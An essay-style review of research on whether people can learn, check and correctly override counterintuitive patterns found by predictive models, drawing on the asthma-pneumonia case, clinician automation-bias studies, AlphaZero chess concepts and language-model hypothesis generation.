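Some patterns in models of real tasks have the shapes that people find hard. In Prescience, the risk of low blood oxygen rose at both low and high oxygen settings, a rough U shape. Reoffending falls as age rises. But an inverse relation is not necessarily hard if the names of the cues lead people to expect it. In a 1975 study by Muchinsky and Dudycha, students predicted a number from two cues. When the cues had no names, students did better if the relations were positive. When told they were predicting a credit score from a loan applicant's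 debts and number of creditors, they did about equally well with positive and negative relations.

It is less clear whether the difficulty lasts. In Brehmer's 1973 experiments, students took longer to learn inverse relations than positive ones but eventually did just as well with them. In 1975, Schmitt and Dudycha reported two experiments, each with two cues, in which students did not learn the inverse relations at all.

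Slovic found part of the reason in 1974, when he made inverse relations much easier to learn by removing the cases in which both the cue and the outcome had middling values. Such cases fit both a rising and a falling relation, so they seem to support whichever rule a person is already using. Cases in which a false belief and a counterintuitive pattern lead to the same answer could have the same effect. People who predicted what older defendants would do probably agreed with the model about 80% of the time without seeing its answers. If so, most cases could not have shown them whether their own rule or the model's was better.

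People can take a while to unlearn a rule. In a 1965 experiment by Peterson, Hammond and Summers, 29 nurses made predictions from three cues and learned the right answer after each one. They ranked the cues correctly by importance within the first 20 trials. After 100 trials, the researchers made the most important cue useless and the useless one the most important. The nurses did not rank the cues correctly again until the third block of 20 trials after the change, even though they had used the old rule for only 100 trials and had feedback throughout. Participants in the experiments on hotel reviews and recidivism judged 20 cases each, got feedback only during a short practice, and had probably held some of their beliefs for most of their lives.

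People also find it harder to learn several cues together. Brehmer found in 1973 that two relations interfere with each other when people learn them at the same time, and that a weak cue disrupts the learning of a strong one more than a strong cue disrupts the learning of a weak one. This is consistent with the finding that the anaesthetists gave recent oxygen readings no more weight than other measurements.

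An explanation is supposed to spare people this slow learning by showing them the weights directly. Miller tested something very similar in 1971. His 444 participants, including 49 clinicians and 49 statisticians, predicted students' examination results from three numbers. Miller told everyone each number's correlation with the results (+0.48, −0.32 and +0.18). The second number was the mark for an essay written during the year, so students with better essays tended to do worse in the examination. Some participants saw the numbers without names, some with their real names and some with false ones. According to Holzworth's summary, every group except the statisticians did worse when the names clashed with the correlations than when they fitted.

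These people knew the direction and strength of every cue, as they would from reading a bar chart of cue weights, but the names still misled them. The statisticians may have avoided this because they were used to working from a correlation without needing it to make sense. For everyone else, knowing the pattern was evidently not enough to apply it. Hammond and Summers argued in 1972 that people often do badly at such tasks because they apply their knowledge inconsistently, not because they lack it.

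Effort seems to make some difference. In a 1977 experiment, Adelman compared participants who learned only the right answers with others who also learned how the cues were related to the outcome. When the subject matter suggested the wrong relations, this extra information did not help. But when Adelman took steps to ensure that participants were highly motivated, those who received it did better. Most people in experiments on human-AI decisions earn a few cents for each correct answer, so they may give up on a strange pattern sooner than someone with a real stake in the outcome.

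## When people are right to reject a counterintuitive pattern

In most experiments on cue learning, the researchers set the correct relation themselves, so a participant who resisted it was wrong. People who see a surprising pattern in a real model can't be sure it is correct. The pattern may hold, as the link between violent charges and compliance seems to among released defendants. It may be an artefact of how researchers assembled the data, as "Chicago" may be in the hotel reviews. Or it may hold in the records but be dangerous to act on, as researchers found in the 1990s when a model learned that people with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia.

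### Asthma and pneumonia

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. This would save money and spare low-risk patients the dangers of a hospital stay. Neural networks made the best predictions. On one dataset their AUC was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each cue a weight. Another system was less accurate but produced readable rules, including one that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death.

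Doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor in pneumonia. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, when the researchers raised the rule linking asthma to a lower risk of death, the project's doctors said it was probably a true pattern in the data. Hospitals usually admitted asthmatic patients, often straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than others. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner.

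An invented example shows how such a pattern can predict well and still do harm. Suppose that 20% of asthmatic patients would die if treated at home, that intensive care lowers this to 5%, and that all of them receive it. If 11% of other patients die, asthmatic patients look safer in the records, and a model trained on those records will learn:

P(death | asthma, usual care) = 5%

A doctor deciding whether to admit someone needs a different number:

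P(death | asthma, treated at home) = 20%

The 5% prediction is correct as long as nobody uses it to choose the treatment. If the hospital starts sending home everyone with a predicted risk below 8%, four times as many asthmatic patients will die. Asthma predicts survival in these records because asthmatic patients received treatment that helped them survive, and those sent home would not get it.

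Testing the model on more records from the same hospitals would not reveal the danger, because those asthmatic patients also received intensive care. Removing the pattern could even make the model look less accurate. Caruana (2022) points out in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* that the original model is good for health insurers but needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatments. The model predicts what usually happens to such patients, which is what an insurer wants to know. Prescience has a similar limit, since it predicts low blood oxygen under usual care.

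The asthma case also shows that overrides can be hard to score. Suppose a model labels an asthmatic patient "low risk", a doctor overrides it by admitting the patient, and the patient survives. The recorded outcome matches the label, so an experimenter comparing the two would count the override as a mistake, even though it may have saved the patient's life. Hotel reviews do not have this problem, because the reader's decision cannot change whether the reviewer stayed at the hotel.

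The researchers decided against using the neural networks on patients. They knew of ways to correct the pattern that asthma lowers risk, but because they could not read the networks, they did not know which other patterns might need correcting. Pregnant women, for instance, might also have received extra care that made pregnancy look protective. They went ahead with models they could read, such as logistic regression. The logistic regression model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could correct this by changing the weight on asthma.

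Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues analysed 14,199 of the patients with a method that draws a separate curve for each cue and a heat map for some pairs of cues. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression on the same data. The asthma pattern appeared again, and chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk of death. The original project had not recognised these two patterns as problems. Caruana and colleagues suspect that such patients also received earlier or more aggressive care, and would remove or edit the patterns if further investigation confirmed this.

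### Shortcuts in medical images

Shortcut learning occurs when a model relies on a cue that accompanies the right answer in its training data but has little to do with the task. *The emerging role of artificial intelligence enabled electrocardiograms in healthcare* describes a review of models for detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Many of the models used parts of the image outside the lungs, such as the marker that identifies a portable scanner. Staff generally use portable scanners for sicker patients, so the marker is associated with worse outcomes.

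A model that uses the marker can score well without learning much about lungs. It might underestimate the risk to a very sick patient scanned on an ordinary machine, and the marker would be useless in a hospital that scanned everyone with portable machines. Ordinary testing often misses these problems because the test cases often contain the same misleading associations as the training cases (*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, 2026).

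Some cues are harder to classify. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* mentions an intensive care model in which a priest's visit strongly predicted that a patient would soon die. The association is real, but presumably people call a priest because they already expect the patient to die. The cue would then reflect what doctors already knew, and the model could make mistakes if the pattern of visits changed.

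### Clinicians who saw a biased model

The doctors on the pneumonia project had a written rule that they could discuss in a meeting, but clinicians who use a model at work typically see one patient's prediction at a time, perhaps with a heatmap. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes an experiment, published in *JAMA* in 2023, in which Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether clinicians in this position would notice a bad model.

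The 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in the study read descriptions of real patients with respiratory failure and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) was to be a cause. Each participant judged two cases alone and then six with a model's predictions, three of them from a deliberately biased version. One biased version predicted pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Another, according to the trial registration on MedPath, always gave a high likelihood of heart failure if the patient's body mass index was 30 or more. Half the participants also saw a heatmap of the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model.

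| What clinicians saw | Diagnostic accuracy |
|---|---|
| No model | 73.0% |
| Standard model | 75.9% |
| Standard model with heatmap | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% |
| Biased model with heatmap | 63.9% |

The heatmaps for the model with the age bias highlighted low bone density instead of the lungs, yet some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in patients who did not have it. Heatmaps reduced the loss of accuracy from biased models by about two percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so a moderate benefit is possible, but even a gain of 7.2 points would not have restored the clinicians' original accuracy.

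These biases were hard to notice partly because they were not counterintuitive. Most clinicians would expect old age to raise the risk of pneumonia and obesity to raise the risk of heart failure, but the models wrongly treated these cues as nearly decisive. Someone who rejects only patterns that seem strange will miss such mistakes and may also reject good patterns. Each clinician also saw only three biased cases, which gave them little chance to work out the rule.

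Some people may barely look at explanations. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), researchers hid an attention test in the explanations, and 87% of the participants who were given it failed. The researchers admit they hid it too well, but also conclude that most participants did not read every explanation in detail.

A follow-up study, *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025), tested 259 clinicians on treatment decisions for similar patients. In cases where almost all of the model's predictions were wrong, clinicians chose correctly 62% of the time without the model and 50% when they saw its predictions. When the researchers replaced these predictions with a message that the model deferred to the clinician, accuracy recovered only partly. Clinicians who saw the message also left more conditions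 untreated than they did without the model, perhaps because they took the message as a sign that nothing was wrong. The researchers could withhold the wrong predictions only because they already knew the diagnoses.

Experience seems to offer some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. On the mammograms with wrong suggestions, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that a language model's explanations raised lay people's accuracy in diagnosing skin conditions by about 13% when the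 AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong, a pattern that physicians did not show.

### Nurses and misleading predictions of emergencies

Clinicians can follow a wrong prediction even on cases they would have judged easily on their own. In AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025), researchers describe a study they published in *npj Digital Medicine*. They asked 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses to review ten past intensive care cases and rate their concern about each patient from 1 to 10. The participants worked without AI, with a predicted chance that the patient would need emergency attention, with annotations that highlighted relevant vital signs, or with both the prediction and the annotations.

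The researchers measured how well participants distinguished emergencies from other cases. Participants did 53% to 67% better than with no AI when the predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. Adding annotations to the predictions made no significant difference. Annotations alone had an effect similar to that of the predictions, but weaker.

A decline can exceed 100% because the measure can become negative. Suppose that nurses working alone rate their concern three points higher for emergencies than for other cases, on average. A 100% decline would make the two ratings equal, and a 120% decline would put the rating for emergencies 0.6 points below the other. At the worst end of the range, participants were therefore more worried about the patients who were not in danger.

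These figures describe the best and worst predictions, so they do not show whether the tool would help or harm on average. That would depend on how often it was badly wrong and how much harm a missed emergency would cause. Nearly all the participants were also students. But without the algorithm, they easily handled some cases that it did poorly on, so they knew enough to correct it but often did not. The researchers think the predictions changed how participants thought about the patients, rather than that participants were lazy or had consciously left the decision to the AI.

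The nurses accepted too many wrong predictions, while other people in these studies of human-AI teams rejected too many correct ones. People can make either mistake when they can't tell which predictions are wrong. Encouraging them to trust the model more would lead them to reject fewer correct predictions but accept more wrong ones.

### Looking for a flaw nobody has described

Engineers and auditors, who have more time than a nurse on a ward, must decide whether a model is fit for use. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations help with that decision. They built flawed models by adding a mark, such as a hospital tag, to the training images of one class. They counted a model as flawed if adding the mark to other images made it switch to that class more than 85% of the time,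 and as sound if it did so less than 10% of the time.

They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a model that identifies dog breeds. Ratings ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned only some participants about the possible misleading cues. Participants saw the model's predictions either alone or with one of three explanations: highlighted pixels, scores for how much particular concepts affected the model, or the training images that had influenced it most.

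Participants who received no warning gave the flawed model a median rating of 3 whichever explanation they saw, and 4 if they saw none. The explanations made them more hesitant, but not enough to reject the model. Among participants who were warned, only the group with concept scores rejected it, with a median rating of 2. Concept scores can work here because the user names a concept to test, such as a hospital tag, but the user must already suspect the tag.

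Explanations can also make a sound model look flawed. When Adebayo and colleagues added the tag to hand X-rays, the highlighting often marked the tag even for models that did not rely on it. An auditor who trusted the highlighting could reject a good model. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of the negative result and argues that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown misleading cues. But even when an explanation contains evidence of a flaw, people may fail to notice or interpret that evidence.

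People may also see evidence that an AI is using an irrelevant pattern and not mind. In *When more precision is worse*, Müller and Klausing (2026) asked 59 people to rate a simulated AI that judged whether trespassers near railway tracks were in danger. Each explanation consisted of five images that the AI supposedly considered similar to the original. If all five had the same background as the original, the AI was probably using the scenery, which had no bearing on the danger. The researchers warned participants that too much similarity could mean the AI would fail on other images.

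On a scale from 0 to 100, participants gave average ratings of 55.0 when the background stayed the same and 53.6 when it varied, which was not a significant difference. Only five participants preferred varied backgrounds by five points or more, while 14 preferred the same background and 40 had no clear preference. Participants did give higher ratings when the images kept a relevant cue, the person's distance from the tracks, the same. They seem to have rewarded the AI for using good cues without penalising it for using a bad one.

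### How to check a surprising pattern

Highlighting can misidentify which cues matter, so it is worth checking that the model relies on the cue at all. *UNMASK* (2026) does this for text classifiers by examining cases where a cue is present but suggests the wrong answer. In the hotel example, these would be genuine reviews that mention "Chicago". If the model labels them deceptive more often than reviews without the word, it probably relies on "Chicago". Other words that often appear alongside it could produce the same difference, so *UNMASK* uses this test only as a screen before comparing altered versions of the texts.

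Testing the model at another site can expose patterns that depend on one hospital's scanners, records or patients. A shortcut based on a portable scanner's marker should become less useful where staff use the scanners differently. But the asthma pattern would probably pass this test, because doctors elsewhere also treat asthmatic patients with pneumonia as urgent cases. A drop in accuracy also doesn't prove that a pattern was an artefact, because the new cases may be harder to predict, as the younger defendants were for both people and models.

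A fresh sample from the same site can only show whether the pattern was a fluke. In the pneumonia data, the predicted risk jumped at around age 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest training on another sample to see whether the jump persists. If it did, it would be unlikely to be random noise, but it could still come from either ageing or doctors treating the very old differently.

Developers can test how much a model's accuracy depends on a suspicious cue by retraining the model without it. If accuracy on new cases stays the same, the other cues already carry the same information, and developers can drop the suspicious one with little loss. If accuracy falls, the cue added information, but that information could reflect a fact about patients, a shortcut or the effect of treatment. A fall in accuracy therefore doesn't justify keeping the cue, since the asthma pattern also improved predictions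 for patients who received the usual care.

Removing a cue may not remove the pattern either. Caruana and colleagues warn that when they drop a cue and retrain, the curves for related cues can change. Without asthma, a model could attribute some of the same protection to wheezing or chronic lung disease. Setting the asthma term to zero in a finished model avoids this, but it gives an asthmatic patient the same predicted risk as an otherwise similar patient without asthma, which is probably still too low. Experts could instead edit the term so that asthma raises the risk, but the records contain little evidence of how much it should. Caruana and colleagues also considered relabeling all asthmatic patients as having died and then retraining the model. This would make the model treat them as high-risk, but it would confuse needing intensive care with dying.

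None of these tests explains where a pattern comes from. To find that out, someone who knows how the data came about has to ask how people intervened before the outcome and which cases are missing. Treatment explains the asthma pattern, and selective release may explain part of the pattern for violent charges. The pneumonia records also reflected doctors' judgment. Patients had a lower predicted risk if nobody had measured their blood urea, probably because doctors tend not to order the test for people who seem healthy. Heart rate was recorded as zero for 91% of patients, which meant that staff had not measured it or had assumed it was normal.

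This check takes little effort, and it was how the doctors recognised the asthma problem. But people can find an explanation for almost any pattern. The predicted risk of death fell after age 100, which Caruana and colleagues attribute to overfitting, since few patients were that old. In a footnote, they also suggest that people who live that long may be unusually resilient. Both explanations are plausible, so plausibility doesn't show which is right. An explanation is more convincing if it also correctly predicts something else in the data. For example, if intensive care produced the asthma pattern, asthmatic patients should be no less likely to die than equally sick patients who received the same care.

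A prospective test uses patients who arrive after the model is finished. Researchers can run the model silently, recording its predictions without showing them to doctors. This shows whether its accuracy lasts as patients and equipment change, but the asthma pattern would pass again because asthmatic patients would still get the same treatment. Researchers have to let the model influence care, ideally in a randomised trial, to learn whether using it helps patients. They could not ethically send asthmatic patients home just to measure how many would die, so they need to correct some of the most dangerous patterns before a trial begins.

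A trial can succeed overall while the model harms a small group of patients. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 patients have asthma, and that using the model raises deaths among them from 25 to 100. If better decisions about the other 9,500 patients prevent 90 deaths, total deaths fall by 15 and the trial looks like a modest success. Researchers would find the 75 extra deaths only if they counted asthmatic patients separately, which they are much more likely to do if someone has already questioned the pattern.

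## Teaching people the patterns a model has found

If a surprising pattern passes these checks, people could in principle learn it. They would then have less reason to override sound predictions based on it, and could use it without a model. Lai and Tan hoped for this in 2019. Researchers have since tried it with hotel reviews, chess positions and medical images, with mixed results. In some experiments people had to remember what they had learned, while in others they could see the rule as they decided, which is much easier.

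### Tutorials on hotel reviews

Lai and colleagues built two kinds of tutorial for their 2020 experiments. One was a list of six guidelines drawn from scientific papers on fake reviews. According to the guidelines, fake reviews focus on things outside the hotel, such as a husband or a vacation, and contain more verbs, superlatives and emotional words, while genuine reviews describe the hotel's physical details and layout. The other kind used ten reviews from the model's training data. Participants guessed whether each one was genuine, then saw the true answer, the model's answer and the ten most important words, coloured to show whether they suggested a genuine or a fake review.

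The researchers chose the examples in three ways. Some participants got ten random reviews, some got reviews that together covered as many important words as possible, and some got reviews that repeated important words after a gap, because spaced repetition helps people remember. Another group read the guidelines both before and after the spaced examples.

In the first experiment, 480 people, most of whom had completed a tutorial, judged 20 new reviews without any help. Those who had a tutorial were correct about 60% of the time, whichever tutorial it was. Only the guidelines and the random examples produced a significant improvement over no training, so carefully selecting examples had no measurable benefit. Differences in training accounted for about 3% of the variation in accuracy. Even so, 90% of those who had both guidelines and examples called the training useful.

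Interviews with the 16 graduate students suggest why so little carried over. All eight who had read the guidelines tried to apply them, but some complained that there were too many to remember. Of the 12 who had studied examples, seven mostly memorised words or matched patterns.

In the second experiment, everyone had the combined tutorial and some people also had help while judging. Seeing the coloured words raised accuracy from about 60% to just over 70%. Adding the predicted label, the guidelines and a statement of the model's accuracy did not raise it significantly further. Lai and colleagues consider this an advantage of training, because people did about as well with the coloured words as with the model's answer and so kept more of the decision for themselves. But the program had already picked out the ten words that mattered in each review and marked which label each one supported,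 so the reader only had to weigh up the colours.

A third experiment compared a linear model, which was right 86.3% of the time, with BERT, an early language model that was right 90.9% of the time. People judged more accurately when they saw the important words from the linear model than from BERT, even though BERT was the better predictor. Training helped with both models, but people's accuracy still reached only about 70%.

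Of the 320 people in the second experiment who saw coloured words, 26 (8.1%) beat the model on their own 20 reviews, which Lai and colleagues take as a hopeful sign. Luck could account for nearly all of them, because about 7% would beat the model by chance if everyone were right 70% of the time and made errors unrelated to the model's.

The tutorial was also poorly suited to helping people beat the model. The model had classified all ten examples correctly, so participants could learn which words it used but never saw it make a mistake. They were tested in the same session, so we don't know whether the small gain would have lasted.

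### Judging lies by a single cue

Six guidelines may be too many. In *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection*, Verschuere, Lin and colleagues (2023) told people to use one cue, how detailed a statement is, and ignore everything else. The cue came from psychological research, not from a model, although the hotel-review model also relied partly on physical detail.

Verschuere and colleagues give two reasons why people are bad at detecting lies. The first is that people rely on false cues, such as whether someone looks away. The second is that most valid cues are so weak that liars and truth-tellers overlap almost completely on them, so people have to combine many pieces of conflicting evidence.

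In the first four of their nine studies, people in the single-cue groups rated how detailed a statement was or, in some groups, how easily someone could check it, without judging whether it was true. The researchers then compared the ratings of true and false statements. The gap between them, divided by the spread of the differences, was between 0.75 and 1.11. When other participants rated honesty directly, using whatever cues they liked, the gap on the same measure was at most 0.10.

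To turn ratings into verdicts, the researchers averaged everyone's ratings of each statement, found the best cutoff in one study and applied it to another. This method classified 65% to 67% of statements correctly when it used ratings of detail, and 50% to 52% when it used ratings of honesty. One person using the method would probably do worse than the pooled crowd.

In later studies, people made the judgments themselves. Four interviewers questioned 44 people and called a statement truthful if they scored it six or more out of ten for detail. They judged 79% of the statements correctly, including 91% of those from truth-tellers and 67% of those from liars. With so few interviews, the true accuracy could plausibly be from about 65% to 89%. The choice of cue mattered a great deal, since people's ratings of how much speakers looked away barely separated lies from truths.

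The most useful comparison for teaching is between one cue and four. In two studies, some participants rated only detail before deciding whether a statement was true, while others also rated emotion, unexpected complications and admissions of forgetting:

| Study | Participants | Accuracy with one cue | Accuracy with four cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 8 | 146 | 58.9% | 54.3% |
| Study 9 | 405 | 66.4% | 59.1% |

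Both groups rated the best cue, so the three extra cues made people's verdicts worse. Verschuere and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which people rated statements on 11 cues. They correctly rated the true statements as more detailed, but they lost that useful evidence when they combined it with the other cues, and their final verdicts were no better than chance.

The method needs almost no teaching beyond a definition of detail and a scale, and it doesn't require changing anyone's mind. Someone who believes that liars look away can keep that belief and still rate detail accurately, and most people would readily accept that an invented account contains less detail. People who rate detail without giving a verdict also don't have to accuse anyone, which may help where reluctance to accuse would otherwise distort their answers. The method's success therefore shows that people can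 apply a simple, sensible rule, but it gives little evidence about whether they can learn one they find implausible.

The rule also has a narrow range. Verschuere and colleagues tested it on accounts of past events that a truthful person could have described in detail, and the liars had been told to lie. A liar who had more at stake or had heard of the rule could add invented details. Hotel reviews are also shorter and less like testimony, so a tutorial that taught only this cue might not produce the same result with them.

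### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

The strongest evidence that people can learn an unfamiliar pattern from a machine comes from a study of four of the world's best chess players. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for ideas in AlphaZero, which learned chess only by playing against itself, without studying human games.

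AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations. The researchers took the continuation it preferred in a position and a weaker one, and recorded the activity inside its neural network at each step of both. They then looked for a direction in that activity, a vector v, that separated the two:

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v·zₜ⁺ ≥ v·zₜ⁻ for every step t

Here zₜ⁺ is the network's activity at step t of the preferred continuation, and zₜ⁻ is its activity at the same step of the weaker one. The constraint requires the preferred continuation to contain at least as much of whatever v represents as the weaker one. Minimising ‖v‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, pushes most of them to zero, so that the concept contains as little irrelevant information as possible. For plans that avoid something, the researchers reversed the inequality.

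This produced many candidates, including familiar ideas and ones that applied to a single position. To find concepts worth teaching, the researchers first tried to teach each one to an earlier version of AlphaZero that seldom chose the same moves as the final version. They trained it on positions that illustrated the concept and tested it on new ones. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. The researchers then dropped 27.1% of the remainder because they did not distinguish AlphaZero's games from human games clearly enough, which left fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

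Each grandmaster solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves and calculations for those puzzles, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody named or described the concepts to the grandmasters. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
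| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. Some of the ideas were strongly counterintuitive. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, to tempt the opponent into advancing a pawn, and then brought it back to that square. The pawn's advance weakened the opponent's king enough for White to sacrifice the queen several moves later and still come out ahead. Without that pawn move, the sacrifice would lose. After seeing the calculations, the grandmaster called the idea "clever", and went from solving none out of four puzzles based on that concept to solving two out of four.

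The evidence is thin, however. The study had no comparison group that practised on unrelated puzzles, so the players may have learned only to look for stranger moves in general. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, though they think players at this level already look for such moves. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The paper gives an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but the standard error calculated from those counts would be at least 0.3, so the gain is less certain than it appears. The study also had no later test of whether the players kept what they had learned.

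Even players who understood a concept did not always apply it. According to the 2023 preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their final comments and then chose another one, perhaps because they were more used to existing strategies. One player found AlphaZero's move in an early puzzle about giving up material for space. In a later puzzle on the same concept, the player considered AlphaZero's pawn advance but rejected it because the opponent seemed able to keep the extra material.

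Chess also has an advantage over most discovery tasks, because a grandmaster who doubts a move can play through the calculations and see where they lead. The explanation therefore gives evidence about whether the move is good, as well as how AlphaZero chose it. Nobody can check a prediction about a defendant's next six months this way.

### Features in medical images

Pathologists examine tissue by eye, so they may be able to adopt a pattern from an image model if someone can point to it on a slide. *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning* describes a model that predicts how long patients with bowel cancer will survive. When the researchers grouped parts of the slide images, the group with the highest risk score showed tumour close to fat, which they called the tumour-adipose feature. This feature was visually distinct and closely associated with the model's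 predictions for whole cases.

*Direct tumour–adipocyte contact / Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Area (TAC/SARIFA)*, a meta-analysis, reports that the model's feature overlaps substantially with one that pathologists identify by eye, where tumour cells directly touch fat cells. Trained pathologists can look for this contact on ordinary stained slides without extra equipment. They record it only as present or absent, which is easier to do consistently but discards some information, since work with models suggests that widespread contact carries more risk than a small area of it.

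Nobody has settled why the feature goes with worse survival. The researchers who described it suggest that the fat itself may matter, perhaps through obesity or inflammatory bowel disease, or that the feature reflects the irregular way some tumours spread at their edges. They also warn that differences in treatment could have affected their results. Pathologists can use the feature to estimate risk without knowing why it works, but as the asthma case showed, they would need to know more before using it to choose a treatment.

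Learning this one feature also does not teach a pathologist everything the model uses. In *Deep learning‐based H&E‐derived risk scores in colorectal cancer*, a study of more than 4,000 patients, those whom models rated as high-risk more often had contact between tumour and fat, but they also more often had well-known warning signs, such as spread to the lymph nodes. These studies establish that pathologists can recognise the feature and that it is associated with poor outcomes, but they do not measure how much learning it improves a pathologist's own predictions.

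Models can also find patterns in images that nobody knows how to point out. In *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, a model identified a person's sex from a photograph of the back of the eye. It was right 86.5% of the time on photographs from the collection it was trained on and 78.6% of the time on 252 photographs from an eye hospital. Clinicians knew of no distinct differences between men's and women's retinas. They don't need to diagnose sex from a photograph, but the task is a good test of discovery because the right answer is easy to get.

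On the hospital's photographs, the model was right about 85% of healthy eyes but only 69% of eyes with disease at the fovea, the small central area responsible for sharp vision. This suggests that the fovea matters to the prediction. From this, a clinician would know where to look but not what to look for, like a reader who sees "Chicago" highlighted in a review.

Yamashita and colleagues have proposed factors in these photographs that people could use. In a reply titled *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) pointed out that nobody had yet replicated the AUC of 0.97 from the 2018 study that drew attention to the subject. In *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2025) looked for differences in how diabetic eye disease appears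 in men and women. They matched the two groups on age, ethnicity and severity so that a model could not tell them apart merely because one group was older or sicker. If a model still finds a difference after such matching, someone has to describe it in terms of features that a clinician can see.

### Patterns written as sentences

Language models offer a way around this problem for text, because they can state a candidate pattern in ordinary words. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Generation with Large Language Models*, developed a method called HypoGeniC that works in a loop:

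1. A language model reads a few labelled examples, such as genuine and fake hotel reviews, and writes rules that might distinguish them.
2. It uses the most promising rules, one at a time, to predict the label of each new training example.
3. A program updates each rule's score according to whether the prediction was right.
4. Examples that too many of the rules get wrong go into a separate pool. When the pool is full, the language model writes new rules to account for them.
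5. The program keeps the rules with the highest scores and repeats the process.

The score of a rule is

accuracy + α√(log t / n)

where n is the number of examples used to test the rule, t is the number of training examples seen so far and α is a constant. The second term is larger for rules with few tests, so the program does not discard a good rule after one or two unlucky predictions.

On hotel reviews, language models' predictions were about 14 percentage points more accurate with the rules than with three labelled examples. Zhou and colleagues also report 88.6% accuracy when they chose the best rule for each review in hindsight. That figure is weak evidence that the rules are useful, because in a task with two answers, a set of rules that often disagree will usually include one that gives the right answer. Readers don't know the answer in advance, so they have to decide which rule to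 follow.

A clearly written rule can also be wrong. Zhou and colleagues present as a new insight that reviews mentioning personal experiences or special occasions, such as anniversaries, are more likely to be genuine. The 2020 tutorials included almost the opposite guidelines, with mentions of husbands and vacations as signs of a fake, and both came from work on the same collection of reviews. Both could be true for different kinds of personal detail. But a reader would find either one easy to believe, so plausibility doesn't help in choosing between them.

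In *Literature Meets Data*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) combined rules drawn from data with findings from published papers. Language models that used the resulting rules were right about 71% to 73% of the time on held-out Chicago reviews. The linear model that only counted words reached about 86% on reviews from the same collection, so the patterns seem to have lost much of their predictive power when they were put into sentences. But the rules worked at least as well on reviews from other cities and websites, with accuracy of 74% to 78%. A rule that genuine reviews mention both good and bad points can apply to reviews from anywhere, unlike a linear model's weight for the word "Chicago".

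The same study tested whether such rules help people. Liu, Zhou and colleagues recruited 60 participants and gave some of them three rules to consult while they judged 14 texts. Nobody saw a model's prediction, so any gain had to come from the rules.

| Task | Accuracy without rules | Accuracy with rules |
|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 57.1% | 64.6% |
| Stories written by AI | 58.9% | 73.1% |

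Both gains were statistically significant, though the gain for hotel reviews was only barely so (p = 0.04). Participants reported using at least one rule in more than 90% of their judgments of stories, and all of them found the rules helpful. These results are probably the most direct evidence that patterns written by a language model can help people make better decisions. They do not show that participants learned the patterns, because the rules stayed on the screen.

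The rules weren't especially strange, either. The three for stories were that AI writes more elaborately, makes fewer grammar mistakes and sounds more formal, which many readers would have guessed. In a separate survey, 30 people with graduate degrees in social science rated the same project's rules for detecting deception at 4.2 out of 5 for plausibility but only 2.9 for novelty. Rules from a commercial tool scored slightly higher for novelty but were much less useful for prediction. The experiment therefore tested whether sensible rules help people, but not whether people would use an accurate rule that seemed wrong.

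Interest in the method has grown since. *HypoBench* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025; revised February 2026) proposes a systematic way to compare the rules that different methods produce. An NBER lecture on AI and economics treats generating hypotheses as a new kind of problem for the field, because machine learning often predicts behaviour better than the best economic theories. The language models in the 2024 experiments are now several generations old, and newer ones may well write more accurate rules. But people would still have to recognise when a rule applies and decide what to do when two rules conflict.

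### What makes a pattern teachable

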